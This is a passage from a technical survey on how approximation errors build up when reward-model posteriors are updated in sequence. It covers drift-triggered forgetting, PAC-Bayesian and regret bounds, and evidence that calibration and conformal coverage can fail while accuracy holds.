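| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | – | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Greedy choice, still learning | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| No learning after the reversal | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When half the users reversed their preferences, PEARL scored 0.040 higher than greedy choice and about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than uniform forgetting. Among the uniform methods, discounting reached 0.614 at best and sliding windows reached 0.544 to 0.560. Resetting the whole matrix when errors became large did slightly better than discounting, at 0.621.

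The comparison with uniform forgetting is less decisive than it looks from these numbers. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tried memories of at most 1,000 interactions, less than one per user, for both windows and discounting. Every method also retrained its network on at most the 2,000 latest observations, so even the versions "without forgetting" dropped older ratings from training. The restored uncertainty affects only which answers the system tries, whereas in a Bayesian update it would also let the estimates move faster.

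Much of the gain also depends on going through the same interactions repeatedly. A live system receives each rating only once, as in the first pass. On that pass, PEARL was 1.3 points behind greedy choice when 25% of users' tastes were reversed, about equal at 50%, and 4.7 points ahead at 75%. When tastes changed over three passes instead of at once, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy choice but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without restored uncertainty. Nearly all of the benefit under gradual drift therefore came from exploring more with badly predicted users.

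The trigger is also an unreliable sign of drift, because errors larger than the recent average are common even when nothing has changed. The third step ran in about 40% of interactions. Running it every time scored 0.637, almost as high as PEARL itself, so the direction of forgetting seems to matter more than its timing.

### Drift without informative feedback

Any rule that forgets in response to errors needs feedback on the cases where the model is wrong. In a simulation with ten fixed answers and fully reversed preferences, greedy selection kept choosing the previously preferred answers. Their low ratings gave no information about the alternatives, and greedy selection scored 0.711, below the 0.776 of random selection. PEARL scored 0.848 because its uncertainty bonus made it try other answers.

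A language model trained against a reward model creates similar gaps. It seldom produces answers that the reward model scores low, so if people come to like such answers, few comparisons will show the change. Errors along the contrast between length and detail are equally hard to notice on ordinary answers. A fixed forgetting factor at least widens the posterior in these directions even when no error has been observed, whereas rules such as PEARL's leave it narrow.

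The system may also cause the drift. Son and colleagues list new information, demographic change and social influence as sources of changing preferences, and they treat present preferences as the ones to satisfy. But suppose a chatbot starts to write longer answers and its users get used to them. A reward model that forgets quickly soon raises the reward for length, and further training makes the answers longer still. Retaining the old comparisons would slow this loop. Experimenters imposed the drift in the tests of both NS-DPO and PEARL, so the results do not show how either method would behave when its own outputs change what people want.

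## What PAC-Bayesian bounds guarantee across updates

Accumulated error is a distance from the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a neural network. A PAC-Bayesian (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bound instead limits the expected loss on new data, and a developer can calculate the bound from the training loss and the stored distribution. The bound holds for any distribution over models, even a very poor approximation of the posterior.

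### One bound, term by term

David McAllester proved a standard version in 1999. As Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, write it, with probability at least 1 − δ every distribution Q satisfies

er(Q) ≤ êr(Q) + √[(KL(Q ‖ P) + log(1/δ) + log m + 2) / (2m − 1)].

- er(Q) is the expected loss on new data when the system draws fresh parameters from Q for every prediction. The loss must lie between 0 and 1. For a reward model it could be 1 when the model favours the wrong answer and 0 otherwise.
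- êr(Q) is the average loss of the same random predictor on the m training comparisons, which must be independent draws from the same source as the new data.
- P is the prior, which the developer must fix before seeing those comparisons, and KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far training moved away from it.
- δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

For example, a reward head might have 512 parameters, a prior of N(0, 1) on each and 10,000 comparisons. If every parameter has a standard deviation of 0.5 after training and the squared means add up to 74, the KL divergence is about 200. With a training error of 30% and δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is √(214.2/19,999) ≈ 0.10, so the bound puts the error rate on new comparisons at no more than about 40%.

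If a faulty approximation makes every standard deviation ten times too small, the KL divergence rises to about 1,316 and, if the training error stays at 30%, the bound rises to 56%. The bound is still true but useless, since a coin toss would have an error rate of 50%. An approximation centred in the wrong place would loosen the bound mainly by raising the training error. The theorem does not involve Bayes' rule, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the framework does not constrain how a developer arrives at the final predictor.

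The bound applies to a predictor that draws its parameters at random from Q, but most systems score answers with the mean parameters. For linear classifiers with a Gaussian Q, the error rate of the mean is at most twice that of the random predictor. A 40% bound on the random predictor's error rate therefore gives an 80% bound for the mean, which is too weak to be useful.

### When the posterior becomes the next prior

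Sequential updating uses the last posterior as the prior P. The theorem permits this because that posterior was computed without the new batch. A power prior also qualifies if the developer sets the forgetting factor before the batch arrives. In both cases, however, m counts only the data in the new batch.

Suppose the same 10,000 comparisons arrive in 100 batches of 100. Even if the last update leaves the posterior unchanged, so that the KL divergence is zero, the square root is √(9.6/199) = 0.22 and the bound is 52%. The 9,900 earlier comparisons improved the prior but do not tighten the margin. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that the bound does not depend on how many examples the prior was learned from.

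A developer could apply the bound to all 10,000 comparisons at once, using the original prior, as in the example that gave 40%. But this requires measuring the final posterior's loss on every old comparison, and sequential updating was meant to avoid needing the old comparisons.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Wu and colleagues keep the earlier evidence by splitting the loss. Write L(πₜ) for the expected loss of the posterior after batch t, and choose a factor γ, usually below 1. Then

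L(πₜ) = [L(πₜ) − γ · L(πₜ₋₁)] + γ · L(πₜ₋₁).

The bracket is the excess loss over a scaled-down version of the previous loss. Its bound uses πₜ₋₁ as the prior and the data from batch t onwards. The remaining term has the same form as the left side, so the split can continue back to π₁. The bound on π₁ uses all the batches, because π₁ is a posterior relative to the original prior, and a posterior may depend on any part of the data.

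The shortest run in the paper's experiments has two rounds. It uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in two halves, with γ = ½:

1. The first half produces π₁. All 60,000 images then give a bound of 0.370 on its error rate.
2. The second half produces π₂, with π₁ as the prior. On those 30,000 images, the error rate of π₂ minus half that of π₁ averages 0.013, and the bound on this excess is 0.136.
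3. The bound on π₂ is 0.136 + ½ × 0.370 = 0.321.

The actual error rate of π₂ on separate test images was 0.139. The table compares this run with longer ones and with three older approaches. Fashion MNIST is a similar set of clothing images.

| Method | MNIST: test error | MNIST: bound | Fashion MNIST: test error | Fashion MNIST: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior, all data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
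| Prior from first half | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Prior from first half, excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 rounds | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 rounds | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 rounds | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

The guarantee holds even though all the posteriors here are mean-field Gaussians, the same family whose errors grew without limit in the example of length and detail.

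Much of the improvement seems to come from better training, and less from the recursion in the bound. In the eight-round run, the last update hardly moved the posterior, with a total KL divergence of about 18. Putting that figure and an error rate of 0.10 into McAllester's formula, using only the last 30,000 images, gives a bound of about 0.12, tighter than the recursive bound of 0.158. The last batch held half of all the data, so the bound loses little by leaving out the evidence from the earlier batches.

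Recursion ought to help most when the last batch is small, as it usually is in deployment, but only that batch can be used to compare the last posterior with the one before. With 100 batches of 100 comparisons and δ = 0.05, setting γ to 1 would add at least 0.11 to the bound in the final round, even if the new posterior made the same mistakes as the previous one. A smaller γ puts more of the weight on that small batch. Wu and colleagues chose batches that mostly doubled in size, from 469 images to 30,000, and leave streams with externally imposed batches to future work. They also assume that every example is drawn independently from one distribution.

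The method does not require old comparisons, because each posterior needs testing only on its own batch and later ones. But it involves keeping every old posterior and running it on each new batch, which would take little storage and compute for a reward head and a lot for a whole network.

### Many tasks from one source

Pentina and Lampert allow the data to differ between tasks. For a reward model, each task might be one user's preferences, and the aim is to learn a prior that works well for users who have not yet given any feedback. The learner starts from a distribution over possible priors, called a hyperprior 𝒫, and uses the tasks seen so far to turn it into a hyperposterior 𝒬. Let n be the number of tasks, m̄ the harmonic mean of their sample sizes and Qᵢ the posterior for task i. The expected loss on a new task then exceeds the average training loss by at most

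(1/√n + 1/(n√m̄)) · KL(𝒬 ‖ 𝒫) + (1/(n√m̄)) · Σ KL(Qᵢ ‖ P) + constants,

where each KL(Qᵢ ‖ P) is an average over priors P drawn from 𝒬, and the constants shrink as n and m̄ grow.

Suppose 400 users make 25 comparisons each, KL(𝒬 ‖ 𝒫) is 5, and each user's posterior has a divergence of 1 from the prior. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.67, which is too large to be useful. With 10,000 users, it falls to 0.31. Of this, 0.2 comes from the users' own posteriors, and only more comparisons per user, not more users, would reduce that part.

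The bound assumes that past and future tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This may be nearly true for new users who resemble the old ones, but it is false for successive months of a deployment in which tastes drift, because December's preferences come from a different distribution than June's. The learner also fits every task from a common prior, so the result does not describe a chain in which each posterior is the prior for the next task.

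### Bounds on forgetting

Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, do study such a chain. They define forgetting as the expected loss on an old task after a later update, minus the loss just after learning that task. Let Qₛ be the posterior after the old task s, and Q the posterior after updating it on mₜ examples of a new task t. For losses between 0 and 1 and a constant λ chosen in advance, the loss of Q on the old task is at most

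(training loss of Q on the new task) + KL(Q ‖ Qₛ)/λ + D + λ/(8mₜ) + log(1/δ)/λ.

The old task enters only through the disagreement term,

D = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · (loss of θ on old task − loss of θ on new task))],

where E averages over parameters θ drawn from Qₛ. If the two tasks have the same distribution, D is zero. Otherwise a few bad networks can dominate it. With λ = 100, suppose that 99% of the draws do equally well on both tasks and 1% have an error rate 0.3 higher on the old one. D is then 0.25, although the average difference in error is only 0.003.

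An earlier approximation error can loosen this bound by making Qₛ too narrow, because the same shift in the mean then increases the KL term more.

Friedman and Meir also give conditions under which the guarantee does not weaken as tasks accumulate, whatever their order. The posteriors must be exact Gibbs posteriors, which multiply the prior by exp(−λ · training loss) for each task, and parameters drawn from the original prior that do well on one task must tend to do well on the others. The expected loss on any old task is then at most the loss of the original prior plus a term that shrinks with the sample size. For an untrained reward model that prior loss is about 50%, so the bound guarantees little more than performance no worse than chance. A stronger correlation between the tasks makes the bound go to zero. Reversed preferences make the correlation negative, so neither result applies.

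In their experiments the bounds were much tighter than that. After 100 simulated classification tasks that shifted gradually, the average loss on old tasks was 2.8% and the bound was 4.8%. When the rule changed abruptly halfway through, the loss was 10.2% and the bound was 12.0%. But they needed test data from every earlier task to compute D. A developer can therefore calculate this bound only by keeping a sample of the old comparisons, and could use that sample to measure the forgetting directly.

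### Checking after every batch

McAllester's bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a developer who recalculates it after each batch and stops collecting data when it looks good enough loses the guarantee. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) derives versions that hold at all times simultaneously. Many of these are as tight as the original at the planned sample size. Others are looser by at most a constant factor and a term that grows like log log t, where t is the number of observations. After a million observations, log log t is about 2.6.

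Many of the time-uniform bounds also don't assume independent data. They need only a martingale structure, in which each loss may depend on the past but must equal its expected value given that past, plus noise that averages to zero. This covers reward models that select their own comparisons from earlier data, as well as changing preferences.

These bounds limit the average, over all rounds so far, of the expected loss in each round. If a fixed reward model has an error rate of 20% for 90 batches, and preferences then reverse and the rate rises to 80% for ten, the average is 26%. A bound of 30% would be correct and tight even though the model got 80% of current comparisons wrong. The average also covers only the pairs that the system chose to show, so the bound guarantees nothing about answers the system never sent for comparison.

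The other restriction is that the prior stays fixed. Wu and colleagues observe that earlier martingale-style work let only the posterior change over time. A developer can change the prior at every update by restarting the bound and dividing δ among the restarts, for example by giving the k-th restart 6δ/(π²k²). In the stream of 100 batches, dividing δ raises the smallest possible margin at the last update from 0.22 to 0.31. The restart itself is the larger drawback, because it again leaves only 100 comparisons in the count. Wu and colleagues cite one method, by Haddouche and Guedj, that updates the prior sequentially, but its guarantee covers an average over the whole series of posteriors and provides little information about the latest one.

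### Regret when every update is approximate

Online learning theory replaces the expected loss on new data with regret, which is the total loss over a stream minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. Chérief-Abdellatif, Alquier and Khan (2019), in *A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference*, start from a known result for exact updating. The posterior counts each loss with a weight η, and the system predicts with the posterior mean. If the loss is convex in the parameters and lies between 0 and B, then after T rounds

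total loss ≤ (average total loss under p) + ηB²T/8 + KL(p ‖ π)/η

for every distribution p, where π is the prior. Nothing here requires independent data, and the result holds even if an adversary picks the stream. With B = 1, T = 10,000 and a KL divergence of 10, the best choice of η is 0.089, and the last two terms add up to 224, or 0.022 per round.

The proof depends on terms from successive rounds cancelling. With an approximate posterior they no longer cancel, and Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues write that "the error accumulates making the regret bound practically useless". They use a different proof to obtain similar bounds for some variational algorithms. These algorithms replace each new expected loss with a linear approximation at the current estimate, and the theory requires the variational objective to be convex. This holds for a linear reward head with the Bradley-Terry loss,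 but not for a network with trainable hidden layers. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues argue that the result should hold more widely and support this with experiments.

Their algorithms differ in how an error in the posterior's width affects later learning. With a mean-field Gaussian, the streaming version moves each mean by η · σₜ² times the gradient, where σₜ² is the current variance. If the posterior has become too narrow, its means move too slowly, as in the example of length and detail. A second version keeps its KL penalty centred on the original prior and multiplies the gradient by the prior variance instead, so the computed width can be wrong without much effect on the means.

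A model can have low regret and still predict poorly when preferences drift. If the share of people who prefer detailed answers falls from 80% to 20% halfway through the stream, a model that always forecasts 0.5 has zero regret.

### Low loss with the wrong uncertainty

None of these bounds limits the distance from the exact posterior. In the example of length and detail, 95% intervals for the contrast contained the truth only 23% of the time after 100 mean-field updates. The KL divergence from the original prior averages about 4.2 for the mean-field posterior and 3.8 for the exact one. In McAllester's formula with 10,000 comparisons, this difference changes the bound by less than 0.001. The error would also be hard to detect from the training loss on ordinary answers.

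Making a Gaussian ten times too narrow in one direction generally adds about log 10, or 2.3, to the KL divergence. The bound in the 512-parameter example rose to 56% because the approximation was too narrow in every direction. An error confined to a few directions leaves the bound almost unchanged, even if a language model exploits those directions.

The regret bound gives its best guarantee on loss at η = 0.089. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this setting counts each comparison at less than a tenth of its weight under Bayes' rule. Once the data outweigh the prior, the posterior is more than three times as wide as Bayes' rule would make it, which far overstates the uncertainty when the model is correct.

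Choosing another loss helps only partly. The Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so a developer could use it in McAllester's bound. An upper limit on the score also limits the mean squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, because the score is never smaller than that gap. But a limit of 0.20 still allows a root-mean-square gap of about 0.45 and does not constrain the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Conformal methods instead target coverage directly.

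### Bounds for reward models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply McAllester's theorem to a variational reward model in *VRM*. The model infers a distribution over the weights of several objectives, such as safety and helpfulness, for each prompt and a distribution over features for each answer, then combines them into a reward. The bound on the share of misranked pairs assumes that the N comparisons are independent draws from one distribution. Its KL term is a sum over all N comparisons, which removes the usual benefit of more data. If the average divergence per comparison is k, the margin approaches √(k/2) as N grows. This limit is 0.5 for k = 0.5, and k must fall to 0.02 for the limit to reach 0.1.

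The sum also covers only the inferred weights and features. The networks that produce them learn from the same comparisons, but the bound has no term for how closely the networks fit those data. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on a cleaned preference dataset rose from 88.98% with an ordinary reward model to 92.36% with theirs. This improvement makes the model interesting but does not support the bound.

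Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, place the PAC-Bayesian distribution over the language model's parameters and treat the reward model as a source of error. Besides sampling error and a term for a common training shortcut, their bound on the gap between measured and true performance contains

(coverage coefficient) × √(mean squared reward error on the reward model's training data).

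The coverage coefficient is 1 if the language model's answers have the same distribution as those in that training data, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. Suppose a kind of answer made up 1% of the training data and the language model now produces it half the time. The coefficient is then about 5. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a typical reward error of 0.1 in training could become 0.5 in use, and more evaluation prompts would not reduce that error. If the language model produces something that never occurred in the training data, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

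Tang and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels do not normally reveal the squared reward error, so a developer cannot calculate this part of the bound. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by reweighting old comparisons to resemble the language model's current answers. It gives an error bound for that method without a PAC-Bayesian prior. Both analyses concern a reward model that minimises its loss on a given dataset or has a given error, and neither follows a posterior through a series of approximate updates.

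## Whether calibration fails while accuracy holds

A model can satisfy a bound on its loss even when its stated uncertainty is wrong. The metrics that developers monitor day to day can also stay normal while the stated uncertainty becomes wrong, which is called a silent failure. For a reward model, the usual metric is accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the answer people preferred.

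### Why accuracy can miss the change

Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, while calibration depends on the whole predicted distribution. If an update triples every reward gap, no pair changes order and accuracy stays the same, but a forecast of 0.73 becomes 0.95. If 0.73 was correct, the forecast is now 0.22 too high. Narrowing the posterior around an unchanged mean has no effect on the ranking by mean reward either. (Calibration can also survive a fall in accuracy, provided that confidence falls with it.)

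Accuracy also reacts late. The predicted probability of a correct choice can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without affecting accuracy, and a slight further drop then produces an error. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) proposes six measures of forgetting that change gradually because they use the full set of output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a sampling rule that followed one of these measures over three epochs reached 41.1% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for a rule that followed accuracy. This suggests that the probabilities reveal forgetting earlier than accuracy does, but the experiment doesn't test whether they are calibrated.

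### Telling seen data from unseen data

In an early direct test of a posterior passed from task to task, Farquhar and Gal (2019, *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*) trained networks on five pairs of digits in turn. After each pair, they measured the mutual information between the parameters and the label. This quantity is the expected information gain that some reward learners use to choose comparisons. The mutual information should be low for digits the network has seen and high for digits still to come. With variational continual learning (VCL), the difference disappeared after the first task.

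Their alternative, variational generative replay, trains a generator on each task's images. Every update starts from the original prior and fits the new data together with 6,000 generated images of each old digit. The uncertainty of these networks clearly separated seen from unseen data. Both methods use variational Bayesian networks, so the difference in results probably comes from the posterior that VCL passes on, although the generated images may also help in other ways.

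The length and detail example suggests how such a distinction can disappear. After ten batches, the exact posterior variance of the difference between the two weights is ten times that of their sum, but the mean-field posterior gives both the same variance.

This failure was also visible in VCL's accuracy, which was poor when all five tasks shared one output layer. A network that started from the original prior each time and used 40 stored digits per task did exactly as well as VCL with the same stored digits, so carrying the posterior forward added no measurable benefit. Farquhar and Gal also divided each model's uncertainties by the largest one, so their test measures the pattern of the uncertainties but not their absolute size.

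### Accuracy and calibration across methods

*Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary networks on four sequences: digits, CIFAR-100 images, satellite photographs and the actions of a trained player in five Atari games. DER++ is a form of replay that also stores the network's outputs for old examples and trains the network to reproduce them. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent, over all tasks at the end of training.

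| Sequence | All data at once | DER++ | Replay | New data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.0 / 4.5 | 92.7 / 2.0 | 91.0 / 3.8 | 19.9 / 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4 / 14.6 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 40.4 / 38.4 | 7.9 / 72.4 |
| Satellite photographs | 91.5 / 4.5 | 77.4 / 11.3 | 80.6 / 11.1 | 19.8 / 76.6 |
| Atari actions | 55.1 / 2.2 | 32.4 / 12.5 | 29.3 / 48.9 | 20.6 / 34.6 |

In most of these failures, accuracy falls a long way along with calibration, so anyone monitoring accuracy would know that something was wrong. On the digits, both replay methods were better calibrated than training on all the data at once, so sequential training does not have to damage calibration.

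The Atari row is the exception, with Replay and DER++ differing by three points in accuracy but by 36 points in ECE. A developer comparing only accuracy would see little difference between them. Replay's accuracy was 29%, and if it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 78%. DER++ probably does better because reproducing old outputs preserves the whole distribution, whereas a stored label preserves only the correct answer.

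Measurements from the end of training cannot show whether calibration or accuracy failed first. *MT-CC* (2026) tracked the gap between confidence and accuracy over successive tasks on CIFAR-100. The gap generally widened, at different rates for different tasks, but accuracy fell at the same time.

### Prediction sets and stale thresholds

The clearest evidence of silent failure comes from Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, who measured the coverage of prediction sets. Split conformal prediction turns a classifier's forecasts into sets of plausible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%:

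1. Take n held-out questions and score each as −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Sort the scores and use the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 200 questions this is the 181st smallest.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires the new question and the held-out ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks, so it falls among the lowest 181 with at least 90% probability. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model gets larger sets. The 90% is an average over possible draws of the held-out questions. For any one draw of 200, the actual coverage typically differs from it by about two percentage points.

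A threshold is set from one model's scores, and further training makes it out of date. Suppose a model gives the three answers to every question probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, and these match how often each is correct. With a threshold of 0.32, each set contains the top two answers, so coverage is 92%. If fine-tuning triples the gaps between the model's raw outputs, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.13 and 0.002. Only the top answer now meets the threshold, so coverage drops to 60%, while accuracy stays at 60%.

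### Coverage loss in fine-tuned language models

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five language models through eight sequences of tasks. Seven used classification or multiple-choice questions, including two rotations of language-understanding tests, shifts into law and medicine, and a mixed sequence. The eighth was code writing, for which prediction sets have no clear definition, so the main averages exclude it. Each task had 10,000 training examples, and training changed only low-rank adapters. The table shows average losses in percentage points across the seven classification sequences and three random seeds. Its last column uses thresholds refitted for each task after every update.

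| Model | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss, old threshold | Coverage loss, refitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 8.1 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.1 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 1B | 5.4 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 24.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 22.1 | 1.4 |

Shihab and colleagues report an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, although the rounded losses for individual models and sequences give about 4.1. In the worst case, the coverage of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy stayed within three points of the baseline. The two largest models lost the least accuracy and the most coverage. The researchers suggest that larger models make sharper forecasts, so a small change in parameters changes the scores substantially without changing the top answer.

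Methods designed to prevent forgetting did little to preserve coverage. On the mixed sequence with Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. EWC halved the accuracy loss to 4.1 points but still lost 28.5 points of coverage. Replaying 5% of the old data cut the accuracy loss to 1.7 points but still lost 22.8 points of coverage. That was the smallest coverage loss among the ten methods tested, and the largest was 30.2 points.

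To find the cause, they compared the distribution of scores after each update in one experiment with the distribution before any fine-tuning. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions explained 89% of the variance in coverage changes, and changes in accuracy explained 18%. Coverage at a fixed threshold is itself one point on the cumulative distribution, so the 89% is less informative than it looks. The 18% is more useful because it means a developer could not have inferred the coverage loss from the accuracy loss.

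Some individual cases are weaker evidence than they appear. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. Pythia 1.4B's coverage on it fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy changed by only two points. But accuracy had started at 0.30 on a three-way choice, which is no better than guessing, so it had almost no room to fall.

The changes in coverage during the same run also look unlike accumulating error. Average coverage over the six tasks started at 0.90 and was 0.67, 0.87, 0.66, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93 after successive updates. It fell by more than 20 points at the first and third updates, and the next update restored most or all of the loss each time. The final value of 0.93 is also hard to reconcile with the average loss of 15 points at the end of training that Shihab and colleagues report for the same model and sequence.

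Most importantly, these are ordinary fine-tuned networks, each with a single set of parameters, so they have no posterior to pass on. The threshold was also deliberately left out of date. The study therefore shows that coverage can fail silently during sequential training, but it does not isolate accumulated posterior error. Farquhar and Gal's experiment does test an inherited posterior, but the model's accuracy was also poor, so it does not show calibration failing while accuracy holds.

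### Refitting the threshold

The repair in the last column, which Shihab and colleagues call calibration replay, keeps 200 labelled examples from every task and never trains on them. After each update, the system scores these examples with the current model and computes a new threshold for each task. The next table compares calibration replay with other corrections for Llama 3 8B on the mixed sequence.

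| Correction | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None, old threshold | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| Rescaled forecasts for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Separate thresholds, 200 examples per task | 1.8 |
| Separate thresholds, 1,000 fresh examples per task | 1.1 |

With 50 stored examples per task instead of 200, the loss was 4.8 points. A pooled threshold does worse because it guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture of tasks. Two equally common tasks could have coverage of 98% and 82%.

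Pooling causes the same trouble when recalibrating the forecasts themselves. Li, Piccoli and colleagues kept validation examples from earlier tasks and used them to recalibrate after each new one. On Atari, this reduced Replay's ECE from 49% to 13% and lowered accuracy by one point. But Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, found that applying a single correction to all tasks can harm the newest. On CIFAR-10, it lowered average ECE from 30.8% to 12.2% but raised ECE on the latest task by 7.7 points. On a set of skin-lesion images, ECE on the latest task rose by 14.8 points. Average ECE alone would hide this, much as average accuracy can hide a loss of coverage. Their method estimates how far each set of inputs lies from the latest task and adjusts the correction accordingly, which lowered average ECE on CIFAR-10 to 8.8% and also improved calibration on the latest task.

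For a reward model, the prediction set contains either one answer or both, and comparisons where it contains both could be referred to a person. Separate thresholds for different tasks would require a rule for grouping comparisons, because preference data seldom come with task labels. Drift is a harder problem. Once tastes have changed, old comparisons are not exchangeable with new ones, so a threshold fitted to the old ones carries no guarantee.

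*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) presents a method that uses each new observation first to calibrate the current model and then to train the next one, so no data has to be set aside. For a target of 90%, the method guarantees at least 80% coverage no matter how the models change, and the guarantee is stronger when training is stable. The data must still be exchangeable, so the guarantee covers changes in the model but not in people's preferences.

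Refitting the cut-off also leaves the model's forecasts unchanged. In the example with three answers, lowering the cut-off to 0.13 restores 92% coverage, but the model still gives a probability of 0.87 to answers that are correct 60% of the time. A system that lowers rewards according to their posterior variance would gain nothing from the new cut-off. If the posterior has come to assign the same uncertainty to ordinary answers and to long but empty ones, a single cut-off also has to treat them alike.

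### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in language models that write down their own confidence. The researchers used self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that sees extra information, such as a worked solution. The model also learns the copy's near-certainty, which is unjustified when it has to answer without that information.

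Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and then on science questions, using a method known for preserving earlier abilities. The resulting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513 on science, which they call "calibration forgetting". Replacing the copied confidence with the share of the model's own sampled attempts that succeed reduced the ECE to 0.126 with similar accuracy.

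However, the sequence seems to explain little of the ECE, since training on science questions alone already gave 0.486 and the untrained model had 0.587. The chance that a correct answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one changed more, from about 0.39 after training on science alone to 0.23 after training on both tasks in turn. For a system that defers uncertain cases, this drop is more serious than a high ECE, because no choice of threshold can repair a bad ranking.

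### Posteriors that stayed useful

Some methods pass a posterior from one step to the next and still produce good uncertainty estimates. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* matched HAT, its strongest non-Bayesian competitor, at about 80% accuracy on a sequence of eight image datasets, and was better calibrated on seven of them. That comparison used separate parameters for each task and tested the network only on tasks it had already learned.

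Milasheuski, Barbieri and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Federated Learning for Continual Training*, tracked workers near robots by radar over three days. Each day they drew samples from the posterior, fitted an independent Gaussian to every parameter and used the result as the next day's prior. The resulting model was about as accurate as one retrained from scratch each day and had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). But the retrained model had only one day's data, while the inherited prior carried information from earlier days along with any approximation error, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Two handovers are also too few to show whether errors build up.

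Over longer sequences, the successful methods limit how narrow the posterior can get. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, show that without forgetting, the variance of each weight in their mean-field network shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/t, which they describe as overconfidence. Such shrinkage is correct if preferences are fixed and every batch is new. It becomes wrong when the same data return and the update counts them again, a case they single out, or when the curvature overstates what the data reveal. With a memory of N batches, the variance instead settles at

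1/(N · H + 1/σ₀²),

where H is the curvature that each batch adds and σ₀² is the prior variance. For N = 20 and H = σ₀² = 1 this is 1/21, the same level that a forgetting factor of 0.95 gave in the example of length and detail.

On 200 successive versions of a scrambled-digit task, an earlier method beat established continual-learning methods in accuracy and in detecting unfamiliar images. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) extends the sequence to 1,000 tasks. Its method caps the size of each update so that the posterior cannot saturate, and its uncertainty remained useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which labels to request. It needed 32 times fewer labelled updates for the same accuracy.

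These results suggest that a long sequence of approximate updates need not ruin a posterior. But detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing what to label mainly test whether uncertainties are ranked correctly, not whether they are the right size.

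## Reward models updated in sequence: measurements and safety consequences

Few published reward models carry a posterior from one update to the next. Most work fits a model to a fixed dataset, or refits it as data arrive, and estimates its uncertainty afterwards. Good calibration in such a model is no evidence that approximation errors would stay small over many sequential updates.

### What each update inherits

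Online RLHF repeats the standard training steps in rounds, each time with new pairs of answers from the updated language model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and Llama as models trained this way. The reward model is a single network, and the loop does not need a posterior.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* adds a Laplace approximation to this loop. The system updates the network after every 200 comparisons and computes the curvature of its last layer from all the data collected so far. It doesn't reuse the old curvature, so an error in one posterior's width can affect the next only through the comparisons the system chose to request. Training changes about six million parameters in the last two layers, while the posterior covers only about 512.

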